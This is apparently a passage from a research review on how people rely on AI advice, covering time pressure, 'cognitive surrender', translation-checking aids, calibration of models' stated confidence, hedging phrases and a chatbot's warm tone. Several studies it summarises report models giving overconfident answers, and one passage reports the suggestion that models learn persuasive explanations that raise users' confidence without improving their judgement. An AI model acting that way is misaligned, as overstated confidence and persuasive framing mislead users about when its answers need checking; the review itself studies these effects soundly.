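Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which delays reduced overreliance and helped people tell right advice from wrong. These findings support using deliberate pauses to help people check advice. The benefit may come from the time people have to think before they see the advice or act on it, rather than from how fast the machine seems to work.

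The evidence on whether people trust fast answers more is mixed. People preferred quick forecasts, but they found a chatbot's quick advice slightly shallow and voted against text that appeared all at once. Speed influenced their judgements in cases where it did not indicate accuracy, which is a problem for users who have little else to judge by.

A slower answer may deserve more trust if it came from a higher effort setting. On Argo-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 did much better at its highest effort level than at its lowest. But a busy server can delay an answer without improving it, so the effort setting is a better guide than the response time.

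### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people accept wrong answers, with and without time pressure. They ran three experiments and analysed 9,593 answers from 1,372 people. Each participant got seven short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

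Participants could consult a chatbot on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The age of the model, GPT-4o, matters little here because the researchers controlled what it said about the puzzles.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 percent when it was set to give the wrong one.

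The chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 percent on average, compared with 65.3 percent for those working alone. Because half of the chatbot's advice was wrong, its users' accuracy was about 51 percent. The gap between confidence and accuracy was about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 without it. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong advice.

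Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be sensible. Participants in this experiment got no feedback and could find out that the chatbot was wrong half the time only by solving the puzzles themselves. Someone whose chatbot had usually been right on similar questions could reasonably have expected it to be right again. Access to the chatbot even raised average scores slightly, from about 46 to 51 percent.

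The 80 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled participants, partly because its mistakes were ones people tend to make themselves. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so some participants who appeared to follow bad advice would have given a wrong answer anyway.

### Time limits, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people solved puzzles, some with 30 seconds for each puzzle and the others with no time limit. Everyone had the chatbot for all but one puzzle. On that puzzle, accuracy was 46.9 percent without the time limit and 32.6 percent with it, so the time pressure was strong enough to harm people's own reasoning.

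People with a time limit followed wrong advice no more often than people without one (72.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6). They followed right advice less often (67.4 percent, compared with 80.3), perhaps because some ran out of time before they could enter the answer. The researchers found no reliable evidence that the limit affected responses to right and wrong advice differently.

The people with unlimited time are more surprising, because they accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers even though they could have worked through each puzzle. If people do little checking when they have time, a deadline can't reduce it much.

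The third experiment, with 450 people, shows that people can get better at judging advice. Some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, more than twice as often as people without money or feedback, and also accepted more of the right advice. The table includes d′, a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, calculated here from the overall rates.

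| Experiment and condition | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot available | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| 3, no money or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| 3, money and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

The increase from 0.3 to 1.2 means that money and feedback made people more discerning, not just more suspicious. Participants received both together, so it is unclear which helped more. Even this group accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and people were no less confident in an individual answer when the advice had been wrong.

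In the first experiment, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, trust still predicted following the chatbot, but the test score did not.

### Whether the result carries over

Someone who doubts that the ball costs 10 cents can check with a few seconds of arithmetic, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The house buyer can't check the assistant's answer this way because she can't read the register. She also has no answer of her own to compare with the assistant's, so if she could only accept or reject what it told her, she would probably accept at least as many wrong answers as these participants did.

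But she can also hire a lawyer or wait, while the participants could only think harder. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show how often people would seek outside help when a mistake could cost them €50,000.

For the same reason, the improvement with money and feedback may not apply to the buyer. Extra motivation could improve participants' judgement because they were able to solve the puzzles. The buyer is already motivated, but motivation doesn't help her read a deed. Feedback may not help her much either if she can't see what went wrong. For example, people with basic French who practised with machine translations became more cautious, but not much better at telling good translations from bad ones.

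The thirty-second limit is also very different from a real deadline. It made a small check harder, but a seller who wants a signature this afternoon can leave the user no time for a useful check. In the rule for when a check is worth doing, a deadline makes the check harder or less likely to catch an error. This can happen even if the user is as careful as ever.

Time pressure also makes people do worse without the assistant. In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice without a time limit solved 80.0 percent of the puzzles when its advice was right and 20.4 percent when it was wrong. With a time limit, they solved 71.3 and 12.1 percent. If these rates held, the chatbot would have to be right about 44 percent of the time for its users to beat the unaided score without a limit, but only about 35 percent of the time with one. These thresholds are rough because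 people chose how often to use the chatbot. Still, they support the track-record position when someone has to decide immediately and would do badly alone, since even a mediocre assistant can then improve the decision.

### Whether reliance grows with use

Repeated use alone does not necessarily make people trust a system more. In one of Efendić's studies, 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches that were still a week away, so they couldn't learn whether it was right. Each participant saw either only fast predictions or only slow ones. Ratings of the fast algorithm barely changed between the first match and the last (4.77 and 4.74), while ratings of the slow one fell from 4.33 to 3.96. People seem to have become more sensitive to delay with experience.

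Delays may also affect who keeps using an assistant. About 22 percent of visitors to compar:IA asked a second question, and each doubling of the wait for the first answers lowered the chance of asking one by 1.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of everyday ChatGPT conversations. Both findings are about use rather than reliance, since someone can keep asking questions without believing most of the answers.

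In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who used the chatbot at least twice expressed more trust in AI than those who used it once or never. But people who already trusted AI may have consulted it more, so the result doesn't show that use builds trust.

There is a good reason to expect reliance to grow when errors are silent. A user learns from experience only about the errors that come to light. If p is the share of answers that are wrong and r is the share of those errors that she discovers, then

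apparent accuracy = 1 − p × r

Suppose an assistant is wrong one time in five and a user discovers one in five of those errors. The assistant seems 96 percent accurate to her but is only 80 percent accurate, an overtrust of 16 percentage points. After 25 answers, she has seen one error, and a statistician who knew only that would estimate the assistant's accuracy at between about 80 and 99 percent. After 400 answers, she has seen 16 errors and the range narrows to between 94 and 98 percent, so more experience has made her more certain of a wrong figure.

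The error can also grow. If she checks half as carefully because the assistant seems accurate, she may discover only one error in ten. Its apparent accuracy then rises to 98 percent, although the assistant has not changed. A user who learned about every error would see the true figure of 80 percent, so the feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment may have mattered as much as the money.

This calculation describes what could happen, but the experiments here are too short to show whether it does. Efendić's participants saw 12 predictions, Shaw and Nave's solved seven puzzles, and Tan's typically finished in about 25 minutes. A longer test would have to include comparable errors in the first and last weeks of use and count how many of those errors users accepted in each. Asking users how much they trust the assistant would not be enough, since their trust might rise only because the assistant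 had improved.

Relying on an assistant can also weaken the skills people need to check it. Shaw and Nave cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who reported that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during endoscopy, an examination with a camera inside the body, can become worse at diagnosis without the AI.

Such a loss of skill complicates the graded position, which holds that people should rely more on whichever source is more accurate. In the earlier example of the roof, the buyer's typical error was twice the assistant's, and the best weight for its advice was 0.8. If she gets out of practice and her error grows to three times the assistant's, the best weight rises to 0.9. It would then be reasonable for her to rely on the assistant more, even though it is no more accurate than before and she is less able to notice its mistakes.

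## Which checking aids improve decisions

Someone who can't read Spanish can still compare two English texts, so a tool that turns a question about Spanish into one about English lets her check some of what she otherwise couldn't.

### Four aids for judging a translation

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed bilingual review first. Five bilingual judges had voted on the right answers, and ten of the 20 translations were safe.

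Participants first decided alone, then decided again with one of four aids. The researchers excluded one person who had failed both attention tests, leaving 18 for each aid:

- Error highlights marked suspect words in the Spanish text, with colours for minor, major and critical errors.
- A written explanation by Llama 3 70B, a 2024 language model, assessed the translation in a few English sentences.
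- A backtranslation showed what Google Translate produced when it turned the Spanish back into English.
- A question table listed questions about the English original, with one answer from the original and one from the backtranslation.

| | Highlights | Explanation | Backtranslation | Question table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, alone | 59.3% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Right decisions, with the aid | 64.7% | 69.3% | 71.6% | 76.5% |
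| Confidence-weighted accuracy, alone | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Confidence-weighted accuracy, with the aid | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switches from wrong to right | 14.4% | 19.2% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Switches from right to wrong | 10.0% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe translations shared, with the aid | 45% | 32% | 38% | 31% |
| Safe translations held back, with the aid | 25% | 29% | 20% | 15% |

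Ki and colleagues use confidence-weighted accuracy as a measure of appropriate reliance. It and plain accuracy improved significantly with every aid except the highlights.

The explanation, the backtranslation and the question table each led people to correct 68 or 69 wrong decisions out of 360. But people who read the explanation also abandoned 48 right decisions, compared with 26 for the backtranslation and 28 for the table. In 31 of those 48 cases, they had been ready to share a good translation and decided not to after reading the explanation.

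People who used the question table had the best final scores, but they were already ahead before they saw it. Their accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, about as much as for people who used the backtranslation (11.3), and the final difference between the two groups was not significant.

### How to build a question table

The table takes four steps to produce:

1. The system lists the separate facts in the English original, and a language model writes questions about them, usually two or three per sentence.
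2. Google Translate turns the Spanish translation back into English.
3. The language model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation.
4. The system compares the two answers, ignoring details such as punctuation and capital letters. It prints them in orange if they are the same or very similar, and in blue if they are not.

Suppose the original says some patients have "very mild symptoms", but the translation says "very severe symptoms". The question "What kind of symptoms do some patients have?" would then have those two phrases as its answers, shown in blue. The user can see the problem without knowing Spanish. She can also dismiss a blue pair that differs only in wording.

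The table covers only the topics of the questions. Since the questions come from the original, they may not reveal a false statement added in translation.

### Why comparison helped more than a verdict

The highlights marked Spanish words that participants couldn't read. One participant complained that the highlights were useless without knowing what the marked words meant. The explanation assessed the translation in English, but participants had no good way to test whether it was right, just as they couldn't check the translation itself.

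The backtranslation and the table each let participants use an ability they already had. If "fell ill" comes back as "became sick", an English speaker can see that the meaning hasn't changed and ignore the different wording. Fok and Weld found the same advantage in explanations that let people verify an answer, such as a path drawn through a maze.

Participants rated the explanation, the backtranslation and the table equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5, although the explanation improved accuracy only about half as much as the other two.

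A stronger model would probably write better explanations today, which could narrow the gap. The experiment may also overstate how well the backtranslation and the table work, because the researchers added errors to good translations. Google Translate had not made those errors and would usually carry them over into English. When the same program translates in both directions, the backtranslation can undo a mistake and hide it.

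A larger problem for the house buyer is that these participants could read the original but not the translation, while she can read only the translation. An automatic backtranslation would give her another document in a language she can't read. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that backtranslation would not suit readers in her position and that the question table would need a different design. She could use either aid to check translations of letters she writes herself, such as a request to the land registry for a fresh extract.

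### Doctors and dangerous mistranslations

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested backtranslation in a setting where mistakes could injure patients. They showed 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions, to 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese.

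All participants first decided without help. Then 35 saw a backtranslation, and 30 saw a label based on an automatic quality score. The label classed the translation as consistent with the original, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it.

The labels raised the doctors' confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6, where 100 means every decision was right and fully confident. Backtranslation made no significant difference (7.9 to 8.6), but the doctors who used it were much better at catching dangerous errors. When an instruction about antibiotic doses was mistranslated, 94 percent of them withheld it, compared with 53 percent of the doctors who saw labels. For a sentence about surgeons draining the patient's knee, 91 percent of the doctors with backtranslations decided correctly, compared with 37 percent of those with labels.

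The labels gave too little warning. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate to life-threatening risk, two got the best label, five got the middle one, and only two got the worst. Knowing that a translation keeps most of the meaning doesn't help much if the missing part is a dose.

The doctors with labels did better on the good translations, so backtranslation may have helped partly by making doctors more cautious. A backtranslation can contain new errors that make a sound translation look bad. The researchers deliberately chose error-prone sentences, so ordinary use would involve more sound translations and more false alarms. In an earlier study they cite, 8 percent of Chinese translations of such instructions carried a risk of significant harm.

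Doctors had more confidence in the labels. Those who used them rated their confidence in using the system at work at 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.6 for those who used backtranslation. A hospital that chose by its doctors' preferences would therefore choose the labels, even though they missed more of the dangerous errors.

### More confidence, but no better message

People can also use backtranslation to try to improve what they write. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 52 people filled in web forms, such as special requests to a hotel, by writing in English and sending a Czech or Estonian translation. They could reword the English as often as they liked. Seeing a backtranslation raised their confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale but did not significantly improve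 native speakers' ratings of the translations.

The revisions suggest why. When people had only a backtranslation to guide them, their changes to the English improved its match with the translation by 0.33 points on average, but worsened its match with the message they were supposed to send by 0.24 points. One person replaced "has expired" with "out of date", and the Czech translation then described an identity card as obsolete.

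This does not contradict Ki and colleagues' finding that backtranslation improves decisions, because Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of the final text and did not ask people to accept or reject it. Most of the translations in Zouhar's study were also good to begin with, which left little room for improvement. The study is more useful as a warning about people's confidence, which had a correlation of only 0.14 with the quality of their translation across all the aids. A user who feels reassured by a backtranslation should ask which specific error it has ruled out.

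### Splitting an analysis into editable steps

An assistant that analyses data could make checking easier by showing its assumptions and letting the user change them. Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, built two such tools and compared them with an ordinary chat assistant. One tool worked through the analysis a step at a time, with editable assumptions and code at each step. The other divided the whole task into assumptions, a plan and code, all editable.

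Eighteen people who knew Python well did two tasks with each tool, for 108 attempts in all. The researchers had chosen and altered the tasks so that the AI, without help, always failed each one for two known reasons. In a ranking of Korean dramas, for example, the AI counted "Unknown" as a genre and overlooked extreme vote counts. Participants knew their job was to find such mistakes.

Participants said that both new tools gave them more control and made verification easier. But in 31 of the 108 attempts, they announced they had finished while errors remained. This happened 13 times with the chat assistant, 10 times with the divided task and 8 times with the separate steps. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The tools did not differ significantly in speed either.

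The study had only 36 attempts per tool, so it could have missed a real benefit. It shows only that checking felt easier. Separate steps likewise had an uncertain effect on the marketing professionals who looked for flaws in sales analyses.

A side panel for questions and editable assumptions both look promising. Participants could use the panel to ask about the data without disturbing the main analysis, and they did so 82 times, mostly to understand what the data contained. This gave them evidence besides the AI's own account. Editable assumptions seem to encourage criticism. One participant said that when the assumptions were fixed, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical".

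These users still relied on reading code, which the house buyer can't do. But an editable assumption in ordinary language could help her too. If the assistant wrote "I have taken debts to mean mortgages only", she could add unpaid property tax and a builder's claim without reading the file.

### Source documents, passages or a written justification

A user who can read the source may not want to read all of it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 answers to questions about three popular science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

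One group could read the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third read an explanation by a language model, which the researchers had told to justify the answer.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
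| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two calculated rows follow from the accuracy, the acceptance rate and the 30 percent share of wrong answers.

The explanation mainly made people readier to accept answers, right or wrong. Those who read it accepted about 60 percent of the wrong answers, more than twice as many as people with the whole article, and rejected almost no right ones. Their ability to tell right from wrong, measured by d′, was about 1.8, compared with 2.0 for the whole article and 1.9 for the paragraphs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so a reader given only that figure could conclude that the explanation saved time and did little harm.

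Whether this matters depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Someone compiling a rough reading list might accept more errors to save 20 seconds per answer, but checking a patient's medication list is worth the extra time.

The kind of support had no clear effect on accuracy for short facts, such as a study's location. For answers that combined several points, people with the whole article did significantly better than those with the explanation. They also did better on average than people with the paragraphs, but that difference was not significant. A few paragraphs can leave out something that an answer should have mentioned, which would be a serious weakness when checking a claim that a property has no debts.

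The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer, so the experiment also tested a biased second opinion. A neutral or critical reviewer might have done less harm. Users create a similar bias whenever they ask an assistant to explain why its answer is right. Many people may also ignore the support in practice. Irons and colleagues excluded articles on which participants did not appear to use it.

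### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to stop and think when they decide. Hospitals do something similar with checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried it with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons.

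The researchers tested three cognitive forcing designs. In one, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it. In another, they had to give their own answer first. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with designs that showed the suggestion and the reasons immediately, but people still followed some bad suggestions when they would have done better alone.

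Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company whose customers can easily switch to another assistant has little commercial reason to offer these designs. A 30-second wait on every question would also take 20 minutes a day from someone who asks 40 questions, so it makes more sense to impose the wait only on questions where a mistake would be serious.

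People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than people who don't. A forced wait may therefore help an organisation's most careful staff more than those who readily accept whatever they see.

Making users wait for the suggestion may work better than just giving them enough time, since Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the wrong answers even without a time limit. While a tool withholds its suggestion, users have little to do but look at the problem. But the meal task suited laypeople, who could make some progress on their own, whereas the house buyer would learn nothing from looking at a foreign deed for 30 seconds. It might help her more to write down what would count as a debt, and which documents should mention it, before the assistant answers, though nobody in the meal experiment tried this.

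### A second assistant as a check

Asking a second assistant the same question takes a few minutes and costs almost nothing. If it agrees with the first, the user has some more evidence that the answer is correct. This evidence is weaker the more often both assistants make the same mistakes.

Suppose two assistants answer the buyer's question about debts with yes or no. Each is wrong with probability p, and s is the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. Both are wrong in p × s of all cases. They agree in those cases and when both are right, so

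chance of error after agreement = p × s / (1 − 2p + 2 × p × s)

With p at 10 percent:

| Share of the first assistant's errors that the second repeats (s) | Chance of error after agreement |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

If the two assistants' errors are independent, their agreement cuts the risk of a wrong conclusion from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If the second assistant repeats half of the first one's errors, the risk falls only to 5.6 percent. The buyer's lawyer is no longer worth his fee once the risk is below 3.3 percent, and agreement lowers it that far only if the assistants share less than about 29 percent of their errors.

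The buyer doesn't know s, but she has reason to think it is high, because both assistants read the same file, which had blurred scans and a missing deed. Nearly every run that counted the food delivery couriers' location reports went wrong, so agreement among those runs would not have been evidence that they were right.

Running the same assistant again is usually a weaker check. Suppose it has a 10 percent error rate, with half the errors coming from cases it gets wrong every time and half from random slips. If five runs all give the same answer, that answer still has about a 6.5 percent chance of being wrong, because repetition exposes only the random slips.

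Disagreement between the assistants is more useful than agreement. Even if the second assistant repeats 80 percent of the first one's errors, it contradicts the other 20 percent. The two disagree in 4 percent of cases, so calling the lawyer whenever they do costs the buyer €60 on average. If the lawyer always resolves the disagreement, this saves her an average of €1,000. But for analytical questions, a disagreement may mean only that the assistants made different defensible choices, as the AI analysts of the football data did.

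The second opinion will be more independent if the user chooses a model from a different company and doesn't show it the first answer. She can also ask that model to look for debts instead of asking whether the first answer is right.

### Asking a qualified person

None of these studies compares an aid directly with a qualified reviewer, but the votes of the five bilingual judges in the study by Ki and colleagues allow a rough comparison. An average of four in five judges voted with the majority on the unsafe translations, and all five agreed on the safe ones. A typical judge therefore caught 80 percent of the unsafe translations and raised no false alarms.

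Half of the translations in that study were unsafe. The table shows what would happen with 100 translations, only 10 of them unsafe, if people made errors at the same rates.

| Who decides | Unsafe translations caught (of 10) | Safe translations held back (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| English speaker alone | 5 | 24 |
| With the written explanation | 7 | 26 |
| With the backtranslation | 6 | 18 |
| With the question table | 7 | 14 |
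| One bilingual judge | 8 | 0 |

The comparison favours the judges, because their own votes set the right answers and the researchers kept the translations on which the judges agreed most. On the original set of 40, the judges' agreement was only moderate. The three bilingual doctors who rated the risks for Mehandru and colleagues also disagreed at first and had to meet to settle on a rating. Bilingual reviewers can make mistakes, so a difficult case may need two of them.

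An aid can still reduce a qualified person's work. An English speaker using the question table would send about 21 of the 100 translations to a bilingual reviewer and miss about three unsafe ones. Under the graded position, this is a good arrangement for a community newsletter. If a mistake could kill a patient, it would be better to send all 100 under both the graded and check-first positions.

The lawyer's separate source helps the house buyer most, but an aid could also save the lawyer some time. The assistant can list every page where it found a mortgage, a charge or a cancellation, and the lawyer can start with those pages. The list can't include a deed that the seller's agent left out, so the lawyer still has to order the register extract.

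## What the assistant says about its own reliability

The house buyer can check the assistant's answer with a lawyer or against a fresh register extract. Without either, she has only the assistant's own words to go by. Phrases such as "I'm confident" or "I may have missed something" could still help her, but only if the assistant uses them in the right cases and she responds to them sensibly.

### What calibrated confidence means

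An assistant's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the assistant is right. For example, 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence should be right.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It claims 95 percent confidence in 60 of its answers, and 51 of those (85 percent) are right. It claims 70 percent confidence in the other 40, and 24 of those (60 percent) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

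ECE = 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.85| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.10

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect, but it doesn't guarantee that an assistant's stated confidence is informative. An assistant that is right 75 percent of the time and states 75 percent confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence never shows which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUC, is 1 when confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly and 0.5 when it is uninformative, as in this example.

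The buyer has one answer, so she mainly needs calibration. A trustworthy "90 percent" would give her the chance of error, which she needs to decide whether a check is worthwhile. An analyst with 100 answers and time to check 20 needs discrimination to choose which 20.

### How well current models judge themselves

The buyer's assistant has to find a few decisive lines in a long file. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports an audit of models from six companies, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that included questions with buried evidence. Of the 167 wrong answers to those questions, 120 (72 percent) came with a stated confidence above 80 percent, and only 15 with one below 50 percent.

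Those counts alone don't prove poor calibration, because a model that is right 95 percent of the time and reports 95 percent confidence in every answer will be confident in all its errors. But the audit also found that when models reported 90 to 100 percent confidence, they were right far less often than that.

Overconfidence can be much worse on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It put its chances at 61.7 percent on average and succeeded 10.3 percent of the time. Letting the model choose probably widened the gap, since it would tend to pick problems whose difficulty it had underestimated.

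GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated, on average, at telling AI-generated portraits from real ones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that its confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Most models tested a month earlier were overconfident, and the worst had 87.5 percent confidence but only 58.3 percent accuracy. Even among the newer models, higher confidence was only a modest sign that an answer was right.

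A model's accuracy or release date is a poor guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so a wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90 percent confidence and 0.36 at 60 percent. Several models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing, although two beat the human tester.

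Some researchers doubt that asking a model for its confidence can ever be enough. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that the reply is just more generated text, because a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do. This explains well why models aren't automatically calibrated, but training can improve their calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised confident errors. Afterwards, most of its errors came with low confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

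An assistant's claim to be "90 percent confident" is informative to the buyer only if someone has compared such claims with the truth on similar registers. The graded position therefore can't rely only on the assistant's own estimate of its chance of error. Like the track-record position, it needs results on similar cases.

### What users take from an explanation

A model can have useful information about its own reliability that its explanations don't convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that models internally assigned to their answers with people's estimates of whether those answers were right. The 301 participants saw the models' explanations but not the probabilities. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

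People who read the models' default explanations generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Their estimates were barely better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging the answers.

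Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, its short ones 34, and its bare statements of an answer and a confidence level about nine. Across the three models, people's AUC, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models may learn to write persuasive explanations because developers train them on the preferences of people who like detailed answers.

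The researchers then selected from ratings they had already collected to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" on doubtful answers and "I am sure" on likely ones. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but didn't know enough to find a better one. When they overrode the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39 percent of the time.

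A well-placed "I'm not sure" would therefore help the buyer only if it led her to wait or to hire a lawyer.

### The effect of "I'm not sure"

People respond strongly to expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 88 percent of the time after "I'm sure it's" and 4 percent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Reliance could also differ between similar phrases. It was 52 percent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 percent after "I'm quite sure it's".

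In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt on people who could also look for the answer elsewhere. The 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most had help from an AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. In two of the groups, the AI expressed doubt about half of its answers.

| | No AI | AI, no doubt expressed | "I'm not sure, but..." | "It's not clear, but..." |
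|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

"I'm not sure, but..." significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal version had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

The researchers placed the doubts at random, as often on right answers as on wrong ones. The doubts helped because they made people more cautious towards an AI that was wrong half the time. In the "I'm not sure" group, doubt raised participants' accuracy from 43.6 to 52.0 percent when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92.2 to 89.2 percent when the AI was right. At these rates, random doubts improve overall accuracy only if more than about 26 percent of the AI's answers are wrong. If one answer in ten were wrong, the doubts would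 lower accuracy by about two percentage points. These differences come from an exploratory analysis, so the threshold is approximate.

In the same group, 34.1 percent also reported doing their own internet search when the AI expressed doubt, compared with 23.0 percent when it did not. But doubt expressed in the first person made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid that wording.

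### Confident wording in other languages

Cautious phrases may work better in some languages than in others. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages and prompted them to express certainty or doubt in their answers. When GPT-4o, the best of the three, used strongly confident wording, it was wrong 11 percent of the time in English and 18 percent in Mandarin.

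The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and showed them difficult geography questions in English and in their other language. Participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
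| Strongly worded answers people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer (product) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The estimates in the last row are rough because the errors and the reliance come from different kinds of questions.

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this may not protect Japanese speakers, because participants also relied on hedged answers more in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues think they relied on them more because hedges are so common in Japanese that they are a weaker sign of a speaker's doubt.

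According to earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite, models rarely express confidence unless asked, and people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. A statement such as "The property carries no debts" can therefore be persuasive without any claim of certainty.

### A warm manner and the decision to check

An assistant's tone could also affect reliance. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, and on average half of the answers were wrong. For some participants, the chatbot used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!". Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

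Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer. It increased agreement with right answers almost as much. That second result narrowly missed statistical significance, as did the result for all answers combined. Warmth may make people slightly more likely to agree in general, rather than worse at rejecting errors. It had no significant effect on accuracy or on whether people checked.

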